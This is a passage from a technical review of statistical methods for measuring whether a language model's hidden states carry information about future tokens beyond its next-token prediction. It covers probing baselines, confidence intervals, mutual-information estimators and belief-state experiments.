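A probe that uses the full distribution poorly leaves a similar gap (the accessible-format problem). Reporting exactly what the baseline probe received is therefore safer than writing that the measurement "controls for" the model's prediction. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that researchers often claim to have controlled for variables when they have not.

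### Related positions and repeated text

Positions from the same document tend to have similar gains because they share a topic and a style. This doesn't bias the average gain, but it makes the average less certain than it would be with the same number of independent positions. If each document supplies *m* positions and the gains at two positions in a document have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent positions. For 1,000 documents with 100 positions each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The 100,000 positions then give about the same precision as 17,000 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is 2.4 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

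A *document-level bootstrap* accounts for this without an estimate of *r*:

1. Draw documents from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many documents as the original.
2. Compute the average gain over all the positions in the sample, counting a document twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

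Because the probes stay fixed, the interval reflects only the variation from the choice of test documents. Retraining both probes on resampled training documents shows how much the gain depends on the training data.

Splitting by document doesn't keep the training and test sets separate if the same passage appears in several documents. If a software licence occurs in both sets, for example, a probe can memorise which token follows each hidden state in the licence and score well on the test copies. The baseline probe can memorise too, but the passage is probably easier to recognise from a hidden state than from the baseline's input, so the measured gain over the baseline is likely to be too high.

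Text that the language model itself has memorised causes a different problem. The model may give almost all the probability to one token at each step, so the output distribution contains little information about which passage it is reciting, while the hidden state still identifies the passage. The hidden state does help to predict later tokens in this case, but the result comes from recitation and may not apply to unfamiliar text.

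### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Testing 28 layers at three distances gives 84 estimates of the gain. If none of the hidden states adds information and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01 bits, the highest of the 84 will still be about 0.024 bits on average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated and this upward bias is somewhat smaller in practice. The bias disappears if the researcher picks the layer and distance on validation documents and then measures the gain once on the test documents.

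| Error | Effect on the measured gain | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained or over-penalised baseline probe | Too high | The gain shrinks when the baseline probe gets more training or tuning | Tune the baseline probe until its validation loss stops falling |
| Overfitted combined probe | Too low, sometimes negative | The gain rises with more training data | Use more data or a lower rank, or start from the baseline's predictions |
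| Incomplete baseline | Usually too high | The gain shrinks as the baseline gets more probabilities | Use the full log-probabilities |
| Related positions | No bias, but the interval is too narrow | Resampling documents gives a wider interval than resampling positions | Resample documents and take fewer positions from each |
| Passages shared by training and test sets | Usually too high | The gain falls when the shared passages are removed | Remove duplicates before splitting the documents |
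| Text the language model has memorised | Often too high for ordinary text | The gain is lower on text written after the model's training | Use newer text or report memorised text separately |
| Best layer or distance chosen on the test set | Too high | The gain shrinks on new documents | Choose on validation documents |

### How large the sampling error can be

Xu and colleagues prove a general bound on the error in V-information. Let Î_V be the estimate that comes from finding the predictors in V with the lowest loss on a sample of N independent examples and subtracting their losses on that same sample. If every log-probability that a member of V can return lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

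|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family, which measures how closely the family's log-probabilities can match a random sequence of plus and minus signs. It is larger for more flexible families. Xu and colleagues state the theorem for a single input, but their proof bounds each V-entropy separately, so the theorem extends to the conditional version, with a complexity term for each of the two probes.

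The second term does not depend on the complexity of the probes. With B = 10 nats, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, it is

2 × 10 × √(2 × 2.996 / 100,000) = 20 × 0.00774 = 0.155 nats, or 0.22 bits

The bound holds with probability 0.90, and the complexity term is added to it. With a sample of this size, the theorem could not rule out a true value of zero for the 0.20 to 0.22 bits that Hewitt and colleagues measured for coarse parts of speech in ELMo. Reducing the second term to 0.01 bits would require about 50 million independent examples.

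A limit of 10 nats is also too small for a large vocabulary. Any distribution over the 50,400 tokens of GPT-J-6B gives at least one token a probability of 1/50,400 or less, a log-probability of at most −10.8 nats. A researcher can enforce a limit by mixing each probe's output with a small share of the uniform distribution. If that share is 1 per cent, the limit is 15.4 nats and the second term grows to 0.34 bits.

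The theorem applies to losses on the training sample, but conditional probing uses held-out losses. For a predictor fixed before the test, McAllester and Stratos give a standard interval with no complexity term. For two fixed probes with losses between 0 and 10 nats and 100,000 independent test positions, the inequality behind that interval gives a margin of 0.086 nats, or 0.12 bits, on the difference between their average losses at 95 per cent confidence.

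All these bounds allow for the worst case, in which gains at single positions swing between the two extremes. Real gains usually vary much less. If their standard deviation is 1 bit, the usual 95 per cent interval for 100,000 independent positions extends only 0.006 bits on either side of the average. But neither this interval nor the 0.12-bit margin includes the excess losses *e*₁ and *e*₂, so even a precise average can be wrong if one of the probes was badly trained.

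### Checks with a known answer

A *learning curve* gives a rough idea of the excess losses. The researcher trains both probes on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training data, and plots the gain at each size. In the earlier example with 8 million positions, the gain rose from −0.3 bits with 1 million training positions to 0.1 with 4 million. An estimate that is still rising is probably too low. If the gain falls as the data grow, the baseline probe was probably the one with too little training data. The measurement is most credible when both losses have levelled off.

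Replacing each hidden state with a random vector of the same length tests the whole procedure. The random vectors should have the same averages and covariances as the real hidden states, so that training is about equally difficult. They contain no information about the text, so the correct gain is zero. A slightly negative result is normal, because the combined probe has more weights to learn. In the "Diego" and "Francisco" example, the result should be around −0.03 bits. A positive result beyond the sampling error suggests that the baseline probe was undertrained or that the comparison has some other fault.

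Random vectors are also unrelated to the output distribution, so they are easier for a probe to learn to ignore than a real hidden state. A more realistic control shuffles the real hidden states among positions with similar output distributions. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) describes an earlier test that groups similar values of the baseline and permutes the other variables within each group. For language models, the researcher groups positions by their log-probabilities, swaps hidden states between documents within each group and retrains the combined probe.

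If the output distributions in a group were identical, the shuffled hidden states would add nothing, and any remaining gain would be an error. In practice the distributions are only similar, so an original hidden state can help the probe recover small details of its own output distribution in a way a shuffled one cannot. Shuffling removes this advantage along with any real information about later tokens, so a drop in the gain does not prove that the hidden state had added something new. Repeating the test with smaller groups shows whether the drop depends on the differences between output distributions within a group.

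These checks look for gains that should not exist. A *planted signal* tests whether the procedure can find a gain that does. One way to plant 0.1 bits is as follows:

1. Flip a coin for every position and add the result to the hidden state as one extra number, +1 or −1.
2. Choose 10 per cent of positions at random and replace their future token with a new label, A for +1 and B for −1.
3. Train the combined probe on these targets, once with the real coin flips and once with unrelated ones.

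The coin flip determines the label at a tenth of the positions and has no effect on it elsewhere. Neither the output distribution nor the original hidden state can predict the flip, so including it adds exactly 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits per position on average, and an affine probe can get arbitrarily close to that. If the loss differs by only 0.06 bits between the two runs, the procedure is missing 40 per cent of an easy signal. A result near zero for the real hidden state would then be weak evidence that the state adds nothing.

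Repeating the test on random subsets of the data gives the *power* of the measurement, the share of attempts that detect the planted signal. Zhu and colleagues computed power by similar resampling and looked for a value of at least 0.8. They also used synthetic Gaussian noise as a signal to recognise, and confirmed that larger datasets gave more power.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang developed control tasks, the random word tags that Voita and Titov later used, to show how much of a probe's success could come from memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

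| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest one is far better at memorising random tags. Weight penalties and smaller training sets could also make probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not do so consistently.

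ELMo's first and second layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 per cent against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes the word itself easier to identify.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for judging probes, but other researchers have criticised it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task for every word in the training set, so the task may be too unlike real language to be informative. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probes received vectors from a randomly initialised model. Control-task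 accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

Researchers can use that dependence to check future-token probes. They assign each vocabulary token a fixed random "future" token, drawn according to overall token frequencies, and run conditional probing with these as targets. If the baseline includes the current token, the correct gain is zero because that token already determines the target. If the baseline contains only the log-probabilities, the gain shows how much the hidden state helps by identifying the current token, which was the problem in the earlier example of "between" and "and".

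Subtracting this gain from the real one would be a mistake, because the current token completely determines the target in the control task but gives only partial information about later tokens in real text. Hewitt and colleagues note that the direct solution is to condition on the current token.

### Testing whether the gain is zero

A permutation test can check whether two variables are independent, whatever their distribution, when there is no baseline to condition on. Shah and Peters prove that no such general test exists for conditional independence when the baseline is continuous. If a test gives false positives at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution with a density in which Y and *h* are independent given *p*, then its chance of detecting any real dependence given *p* is also at most 5 per cent, however large the sample.

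The reason is similar to the San Diego problem. Whenever the hidden state seems to help in a finite sample, tiny differences in the baseline could already determine the answer. A test that guards against every such explanation can never reject them all. This is a real possibility with language models, because a difference between 0.980 and 0.981 may identify the city.

The result does not apply when the baseline takes only a few discrete values, because a researcher can test for independence separately at each value. Sorting output distributions into a small number of groups therefore allows a valid test, but it only tests whether the hidden state adds information beyond the group labels. A test that uses the full distribution as the baseline needs assumptions about how the baseline relates to the other variables.

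Shah and Peters propose a test that uses two regressions. The researcher takes one number from the hidden state and an indicator that is 1 when the future token is "Diego", and predicts each from the baseline. The researcher then multiplies the two prediction errors at each position and tests whether the average product is zero. This works if the product of the regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true conditional averages, shrinks faster than 1/N, where N is the number of positions. With 100,000 positions, that product has to be well below 0.00001. The test can also miss a dependence that doesn't produce a covariance between the two prediction errors.

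Conditional V-information avoids part of the difficulty by considering only predictors in V, but a gain near zero is still hard to test. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) studies how much worse predictions get when some inputs are removed. One of its measures, the reduction in cross-entropy divided by the entropy of the outcome, is closely related to conditional probing.

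The usual confidence intervals work when the true gain is positive and the predictors are accurate enough. If the true gain is zero, both probes approach the same predictor as the data grow. Their losses at each position converge, so the estimated gain and its standard error both shrink towards zero. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error, which the usual test relies on, then no longer follows a normal distribution. The test may produce too many false positives or almost none, depending on how the probes were trained.

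Their solution is to measure the two losses on different data. The baseline loss comes from one half of the documents and the combined loss from the other, and the standard error is

√(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the losses at single positions, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of positions. This remains positive when the gain is zero, but it is much larger than before, because difficult positions no longer cancel out. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 4 bits and each half has 50,000 independent positions. The standard error is then 0.025 bits. Comparing both probes on all 100,000 positions, with gains that have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, would give 0.0016.

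Williamson and colleagues also recommend *cross-fitting*, which rotates the training and test data so that every part of the dataset serves as test data. Cross-fitting makes the intervals valid for flexible predictors. This is a separate purpose from that of the split, and the two can be combined. Their theory assumes independent observations, so for language models the folds should consist of whole documents and the standard errors should account for dependence between positions.

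With enough data, even a gain of 0.001 bits can be statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the gain exceeds a minimum β that would matter in practice:

*t* = (measured gain − β) / standard error

If the measured gain is 0.1 bits, the minimum is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.025, then *t* = (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.025 = 2.0. This exceeds 1.64, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Researchers should set the minimum before seeing the results.

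The theory also requires the excess losses to be small compared with 1/√N, which is about 0.003 for 100,000 examples. The 4,096 extra weights in the "Diego" and "Francisco" probe added an estimated 0.02 nats of excess loss, well above 0.003, so that probe would not meet the condition. A hidden state that adds a little information could then show no significant gain, and an undertrained baseline probe could make a hidden state that adds no information appear to give a significant gain.

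Testing all 84 combinations of layer and distance at the 5 per cent level would produce about four false positives on average if there were no real gains. Dividing the level by 84 keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent, but makes small gains hard to detect. A less strict option is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported gains. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts part of Williamson and colleagues' theory for this purpose.

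## Estimating mutual information from compressed codes or with neural bounds

A probe's gain depends on its predictive family, so some researchers prefer to estimate mutual information, whose definition involves no choice of predictors. But a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of continuous numbers, and the same state almost never occurs twice, so nobody can count how often it occurs with a particular future token. One method replaces hidden states with a few hundred codes and counts the codes. Another trains a neural network to find a lower bound on the mutual information. Both methods have problems when the estimate has to be conditional on the next-token prediction.

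### Replacing hidden states with codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues count codes in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Their tool is a *vector-quantised autoencoder*, which works in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns a block of hidden states into one short vector.
2. The program finds the nearest vector in a codebook of K learned vectors. The number of that entry is the block's code.
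3. A decoder network tries to reconstruct the original hidden states from the codebook vector.

The autoencoder trains without labels, mainly by minimising the reconstruction error. Other loss terms keep the encoder's vectors close to the codebook, push the codebook vectors apart and encourage the use of many codes.

Once two sets of hidden states have codes Z and W, the researchers estimate their mutual information from frequencies:

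Î(Z; W) = Σ p̂(z, w) log₂ [p̂(z, w) / (p̂(z) p̂(w))]

Here p̂ is the share of examples with a given code or pair of codes. Suppose Z and W each have two codes, and the four pairs occur 40, 10, 10 and 40 times in 100 examples. Each code of W occurs half the time, so W's entropy is 1 bit. Once Z is known, one code of W has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits of entropy. The estimated mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

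Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then divide each estimate by the largest one in the same comparison. The top score is therefore always 1, whether the largest estimate was 3 bits or 0.03 bits, so the scores show how information changes with distance but not how much there is.

To test the method, they drew a label A from 1,024 possibilities, set a second label B equal to A with a chosen probability, and assigned real hidden states to every label. The estimates rose as the labels became more dependent, even when 16 unrelated prompts shared each label. This is good evidence that the codes can rank amounts of ordinary mutual information, but the test did not cover conditional mutual information.

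### Results on a grammar, paths and web text

The main experiments used models with the GPT-3 Small architecture. The researchers assigned each prompt one of 256 codes, based on its hidden states at every position and in every layer except the last. As the model generated its continuation, they assigned one of 64 codes to the final-layer hidden state at each position. That state determines the output distribution, so its code summarises what the model was about to write there.

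In the first task, the model continued sequences of symbols from an artificial grammar. The prompt's code shared the most information with the state that produced the next symbol. Ten positions later, the shared-information score had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. A 24-layer model with over 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline.

The second task was to find a path through a small graph. The prompt listed the graph's edges in random order, and the answer ran from node 1 to node 2, the goal, through two intermediate nodes on short paths or four on long ones. Information about later nodes stayed comparatively high. On short paths, the prompt's code even shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. A simpler possible explanation is that the second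 intermediate node always appears next to the goal in one of the listed edges.

Each graph also contained a second correct path, which the model did not choose, and at least one decoy of the same length that never reached the goal. Among the examples that the model solved, the researchers compared what the prompt's code revealed about the alternative path with what it revealed about a decoy:

| Paths | Training | Information on alternative ÷ information on decoy | Accuracy |
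|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Several tokens ahead | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios exceed 1, so the codes reflect more than a list of the nodes in the prompt. They don't show that the model compared the two routes, since a representation that only marked the neighbours of node 2 would also favour the alternative path over the decoy. The ratios for short and long paths are not directly comparable, because the researchers gave each short path a single code but averaged the information about individual nodes for long paths. The revised paper reports no consistent differences between models trained to predict the next token and models trained to predict several tokens ahead.

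For web text, an eight-layer model was trained, and each block of 16 consecutive positions was given its own code, one layer at a time. The most recent block and the last layers shared the most information with the model's next decision, and earlier blocks shared progressively less. The setup partly guarantees this pattern, because the most recent block in the last layer includes the state that produces the next token.

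The hidden states of a whole prompt identify the prompt, so they contain all the information it gives about the continuation. All the prompt-wide scores measure how much of this information survives compression, so a low score may mean that the code discarded it. In the short-path task, the autoencoder reduced about 591,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, at most 8 bits, and the typical reconstruction error was 0.75 times the size of the input.

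### How much the next token explains

None of these results for later positions is conditioned on the model's next-token decision. In the grammar task, a prompt's code may identify the next symbol, which may in turn help to predict the ones after it, as in the New York example. The decline over ten positions would look much the same if the code contained no information about later symbols beyond what the next symbol implies.

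This objection applies less to path-finding. Every answer begins with node 1, so the next token at the end of the prompt is always the same, and conditioning on it changes nothing. Knowing the first intermediate node also barely helps in guessing the second. The researchers shuffled the labels 3 to 28 in every example, so one node rules out only one of 26 labels for the other, which provides only 0.06 bits. The information about later nodes must therefore come from somewhere else in the prompt's hidden states. It could still be a record of the listed edges rather than a path the model has worked out.

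Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make one conditional estimate, on the web text. Let D be the code of the state that produces the next token, B the code of the last prompt position at some layer, and A the code of the 15 positions before it. They estimate how much information A adds about D once B is known, and report a normalised value of about 0.3. Because the whole block scored much higher without conditioning, they conclude that most of its information about D comes from the last position.

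The derivation in their appendix doesn't support this. By the chain rule, the quantity they want is

I(A; D | B) = I(A, B; D) − I(B; D)

but the appendix subtracts I(A; D) instead. That gives I(B; D | A), which is what the last position adds to the 15 before it. The two can be completely different. If A determines a 1-bit decision and B is irrelevant, A adds 1 bit to B, but the formula in the appendix gives 1 − 1 = 0.

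The researchers also did not measure I(A; D) directly. They assumed that web text has the same statistics at every position, so that 15 positions are as informative about the state just after them wherever they occur. They then used the value for a 16-position block in place of the 15-position one, on the grounds that one more position of context adds little. After these substitutions, the estimate is

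I(last 16 positions; next decision) − I(last 16 positions; decision after that)

A value of 0.3 is the drop in the block's score when the target moves one position later. The chain rule also requires a pair of codes for A and B, and a single code for 16 positions is not equivalent to that pair. The estimate is about the next token, so it does not measure whether hidden states add information about later tokens beyond what the output distribution provides.

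### Bias from counting

The obvious way to fix the grammar result is to condition on the current decision, using the researchers' existing 64 codes for it. This requires counting triples of codes, and there are very many possible triples.

Count-based mutual information is too high on average. It can never be negative, so when two codes are unrelated and the true value is 0, every error pushes it upwards. The size of the bias follows from the bias in entropy. A random sample looks more uneven than the distribution it came from, so an entropy estimated from the frequencies of K codes in N independent examples is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats. Mutual information equals H(Z) + H(W) − H(Z, W), and the pair (Z, W) has K_Z K_W possible values. The bias is therefore

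[(K_Z K_W − 1) − (K_Z − 1) − (K_W − 1)] / (2N) = (K_Z − 1)(K_W − 1) / (2N)

With 256 and 64 codes and 100,000 examples, this bias is 255 × 63 / 200,000 = 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits. The appendix to *Internal Planning in Language Models* gives the bias a minus sign and corrects for it by adding the same amount, which would double the error. The sign error probably matters little for the published values, because the researchers had very large samples and got essentially the same results with another estimator. The bias also can't explain the path ratios, because adding the same amount to a ratio's numerator and denominator moves it towards 1.

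For the conditional version, the bias applies separately within each of the K_C codes of the conditioning variable. Each of these groups has only a fraction of the examples, and averaging over the groups gives

K_C (K_Z − 1)(K_W − 1) / (2N)

With 64 conditioning codes, this comes to 64 × 16,065 / 200,000 = 5.1 nats. But the later decision has only 64 codes, so no estimate can exceed ln 64 = 4.16 nats. The approximation fails because it requires many examples of each combination of codes, and here there are about a million combinations for 100,000 examples. If the codes are unrelated and all equally common, calculating the expected counts directly gives an estimate of about 2.3 nats, although the true value is 0.

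Taking one example from each of the 4 million sequences in the grammar collection would reduce the bias to about 0.13 nats. Reducing it to 0.01 nats would take about 51 million examples. A researcher can also estimate the bias by shuffling the prompt codes among examples with the same conditioning code and repeating the calculation.

Guaranteeing an estimate's accuracy takes more data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives a sample size that is large enough for any distribution and grows roughly with the product of the two variables' code counts. With 256 codes for one variable and 64 for the other, estimating the mutual information to within 0.1 nats with 95 per cent confidence takes about 930 million independent examples by this formula, before any conditioning.

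Using fewer codes reduces the bias but makes the baseline coarser. Compressing Z or W cannot raise their mutual information, so apart from sampling error, an estimate from codes can be too low but not too high. Compressing the conditioning variable, however, can raise the conditional estimate. In the New York and Los Angeles example, suppose the code for the current decision merges "New" with "Los" while the code for the hidden state keeps them apart. The conditional estimate is then 1 bit, even though the output distribution already determines the second word.

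### The objections to V-information

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that their method is safer than probing or V-information. They object, among other things, that a probe's loss depends on how much the target varies. In a discrete version of their example, an input X takes ten values with equal probability. One target is always 0, and the other equals X half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe predicts the constant target perfectly but makes mistakes on the other, which could suggest that X is more informative about the constant.

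This is a fair criticism of raw loss or accuracy, but Xu and colleagues define V-information as the reduction in loss relative to a predictor with no input. For the constant target, the loss without input is already 0, so the gain is 0. For the other target, any predictor family that can read off the value of X lowers the loss from 2.66 bits to 1 bit. This gain of 1.66 bits equals the mutual information.

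Their second objection is that V-information can depend on the target's scale. Let X and ε be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let the target be *a*(X + ε) for some nonzero constant *a*. Changing *a* is like changing the unit of measurement, so it doesn't affect the mutual information between X and the target. But with the fixed-variance Gaussian predictors mentioned earlier, V-information is *R*² times the variance of the target. Here that is ½ × 2*a*² = *a*², so multiplying the target by 10 multiplies V-information by 100.

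The calculation is correct, but it depends on the fixed variance. If the predictors may also choose their variance, the gain is

½ ln(2*a*² / *a*²) = ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats

for every *a*, which is the true mutual information. Tokens have no scale at all, and renumbering the vocabulary only reorders the rows of a probe's output matrix. The objection therefore applies to probes that predict future hidden states by squared error, and leaves conditional probing with log-loss on tokens untouched.

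The objection about probe capacity is stronger, because a large probe can learn a relationship that the language model never uses. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried two-layer probes on the 24-layer model. Their predictions were clearly better than chance only for the next symbol, and V-information was no more informative. Overfitting is a likely cause, since the probes received every hidden state in the prompt, up to about 590,000 numbers at once. The researchers argue that the two-layer results set an upper limit for linear probes, but this is true only of the best possible probes in each family, and a trained linear probe can easily beat an overfitted larger one.

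V-information also failed their test with 1,024 labels, probably because of how the probes were fitted. The hidden states had about 84,000 dimensions, and a linear map can normally send 1,024 such points to any targets. If *r* is the probability that B equals A, the best linear predictor explains a share (*r* − (1 − *r*)/1023)² of the variance in the second set of states. This share increases with *r* when *r* is above 1/1,024, so the exact V-information would have ranked the cases correctly.

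Learned codes also require choices, including the codebook size, the encoder and the weights of the training terms, and they are sensitive to scale. For example, a hidden state might contain two independent numbers, one ±1 and the other ±0.1, with only the smaller one predicting the future token. With two codes, the autoencoder minimises reconstruction error by recording the larger number, so the code carries 0 bits about the token. Multiplying the smaller number by 100 raises this to 1 bit. Normalising each number first would fix this example, but in general an autoencoder keeps whatever varies most, which may have little to do with later tokens.

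Compressing a hidden state into a code limits how much of its information remains, whereas a probe limits how the predictor can use the hidden state. Some restriction is necessary because the exact conditional mutual information is practically zero for a real transformer. A conditional estimate from codes would also fall to zero as the codes became finer, given unlimited data, so the codebook size should be reported with the result, just as the predictive family should be for a probe.

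### Neural bounds

Neural estimators work on the original vectors. The *contrastive* bound, also known as InfoNCE or CPC, turns estimation into a matching game. A network receives a batch of N pairs (x, y) and computes a score *s*(x, y) for every combination. Softmax turns the scores for each x into probabilities over the N candidates for its partner, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability of the true partner). Then, on average over batches,

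I(X; Y) ≥ ln N − loss

A network that learns nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/N, so its loss is ln N and the bound is 0. The loss can't fall below 0, so the bound can't exceed ln N, however large the mutual information is. For a batch of 128, the bound can be at most 4.85 nats, or 7 bits.

The *Donsker–Varadhan* bound has no such ceiling. It uses a network *f* that should give high values to real pairs and low values to shuffled ones:

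I(X; Y) ≥ E_real[*f*] − ln E_shuffled[exp *f*]

Because the second average is over exp(*f*), a few shuffled pairs with very high values of *f* can dominate it, and the sample may not include any of them. McAllester and Stratos show that N examples miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. If *f* equals F on such an event, the true average is at least exp(F)/N, so an estimate that allows for the missed event can't exceed F − (F − ln N) = ln N. Reported values above ln N from this bound don't allow for such an event.

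Xu and colleagues note that the variance of a related bound, NWJ, grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) tested several estimators for basic consistency, such as whether the estimate is zero for independent data and doubles for two independent copies of a problem. None passed every test. Estimators that model the data's distribution did badly when mutual information was low, and those that compare real pairs with shuffled ones did badly when it was high.

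*DEMI* (2020) repeated such tests on images of handwritten digits, with more favourable results. Most methods behaved reasonably when more of the image was visible or when redundant data was added, and InfoNCE did best overall. The paper justifies these tests by arguing that many applications only need to increase mutual information, and the exact value matters less. Measuring what a hidden state adds is different because it depends on a small difference between two values.

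### Subtracting two estimates

The chain rule seems to offer an easy route to the conditional quantity:

I(Y; *h* | *p*) = I(Y; *h*, *p*) − I(Y; *p*)

A researcher could estimate both terms on the right with a neural bound and subtract. McAllester and Stratos did not test this, but their experiments show what can happen. They applied several estimators to pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose mutual information they could calculate, with batches of 128 examples. They tuned every method to come as close as possible to the known answer, so the results, in nats, are the best case:

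| | True value | Contrastive bound | Donsker–Varadhan bound | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dependence | 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 4.19 |
| Medium dependence | 18.41 | 4.82 | 10.27 | 18.38 |
| Strong dependence | 106.29 | 4.85 | 61.96 | 104.18 |
| Strong minus medium | 87.88 | 0.03 | 51.69 | 85.80 |

The contrastive bound reaches its ceiling in both of the larger cases, so a difference of 88 nats almost disappears. The last column subtracts one trained model's cross-entropy from another's, as conditional probing does. This method is far more accurate here, but its Gaussian models had the correct form, which a probe on real text will not have.

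Information about a single future token is usually well below the ceiling, so saturation is less of a danger than these figures suggest. But a bound can fall short long before it saturates, as the first row shows. The shortfall may also differ between the two terms, so the difference between two bounds is not itself a bound, as with the losses of two probes. In the earlier invented example, the output distribution provides 2.8 bits about the future token, and the output distribution and hidden state together provide 3.1, a difference of 0.3 bits. If a bound recovers 90 per cent of the smaller amount and 80 per cent of the larger one, the estimated difference is 2.48 − 2.52 = −0.04 bits. With the percentages exchanged, it is 2.79 − 2.24 = 0.55 bits.

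McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit on every method that guarantees a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose an estimator takes N independent examples, with N at least 50, and its output is below the true mutual information at least 99 per cent of the time for any distribution. Then its output is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96 per cent. For 100,000 examples, the limit is 28 nats. They estimated 120 bits (83 nats) for pairs of related news articles, and a lower bound that high with this guarantee would need around 10¹⁷ examples.

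A token from a vocabulary of 50,400 can carry at most 10.8 nats, so this theorem doesn't rule out a useful lower bound on I(Y; *h*, *p*). The obstacle is the subtracted term, I(Y; *p*). To be sure of not overestimating the difference, the researcher needs an upper bound on this term, and therefore a lower bound on H(Y | *p*), the loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the output distribution. Training a probe can show that some loss is achievable, but not that no better predictor exists. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower bound on entropy to proving that superintelligence does not exist, and conclude that it is unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible.

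## Testing the method on data whose hidden structure is known

Nobody knows how many bits a hidden state should add on ordinary text, so a measured 0.3 bits can't be checked against a correct answer, but artificial processes provide one. In the copy and XOR processes, the observer knew where each block of three bits began. A language model has to work that out from the tokens, as does the ideal observer in the published experiments.

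### Different beliefs with the same next-token prediction

A *hidden Markov model* has a set of internal states. At each step it emits a token and then moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The observer knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens, so it updates its belief state after each one.

Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who has just read 0 and then 1 knows that a random bit comes next, because no other part of the cycle can produce 0 followed by 1. After reading 1 and then 0, the observer has two equally likely explanations. Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, or the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed.

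| Tokens read so far | Belief that the next token is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In all three cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the token after it differ, so the belief state contains information that the next-token probabilities don't. This extra information shrinks as the observer reads more tokens. Once the observer knows the internal state, that state can also be worked out from the next-token probabilities (certainly 0, certainly 1 or even odds), so the belief state adds nothing.

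### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two processes. Each hidden state had 64 numbers, and the context was ten tokens long. The researchers then fitted an affine map from the hidden states to the ideal observer's belief states. In the first process, Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, and the map recovered the belief states from the last layer. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the plot.

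The second process, *Random-Random-XOR*, is the earlier XOR process with an observer who has to infer the phase. It has 36 belief states. In five of them the observer is certain of the internal state, and the other 31 arise while the observer is still working out the phase. Many of the 36 share a next-token prediction. The map failed on every individual layer, including the last, but it worked when the researchers joined the hidden states from all layers into one vector. Distances between pairs of belief states in the network's representation matched the true distances between beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31.

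The 0.95 is more informative than the 0.31. The "representation" here is the output of a map that the researchers trained to reproduce the beliefs, so once the fit is good, the 0.31 mostly describes how beliefs and next-token predictions are related in the process itself. The good fit is still evidence that the hidden state holds information beyond the next-token prediction, because no function of the true next-token probabilities, linear or not, can separate two beliefs that give the same probabilities.

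Overfitting probably doesn't explain the result either. Only 1,046 different prefixes of up to ten tokens can occur in this process, and the joined vector has at least 256 numbers. A map of that size would explain about a quarter of the variance of an unrelated target on its own training data, far below 0.95. But Shai and colleagues describe held-out tests only for Mess3, so the exact figure for the XOR process is somewhat uncertain.

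### Why the last layer can lose the distinction

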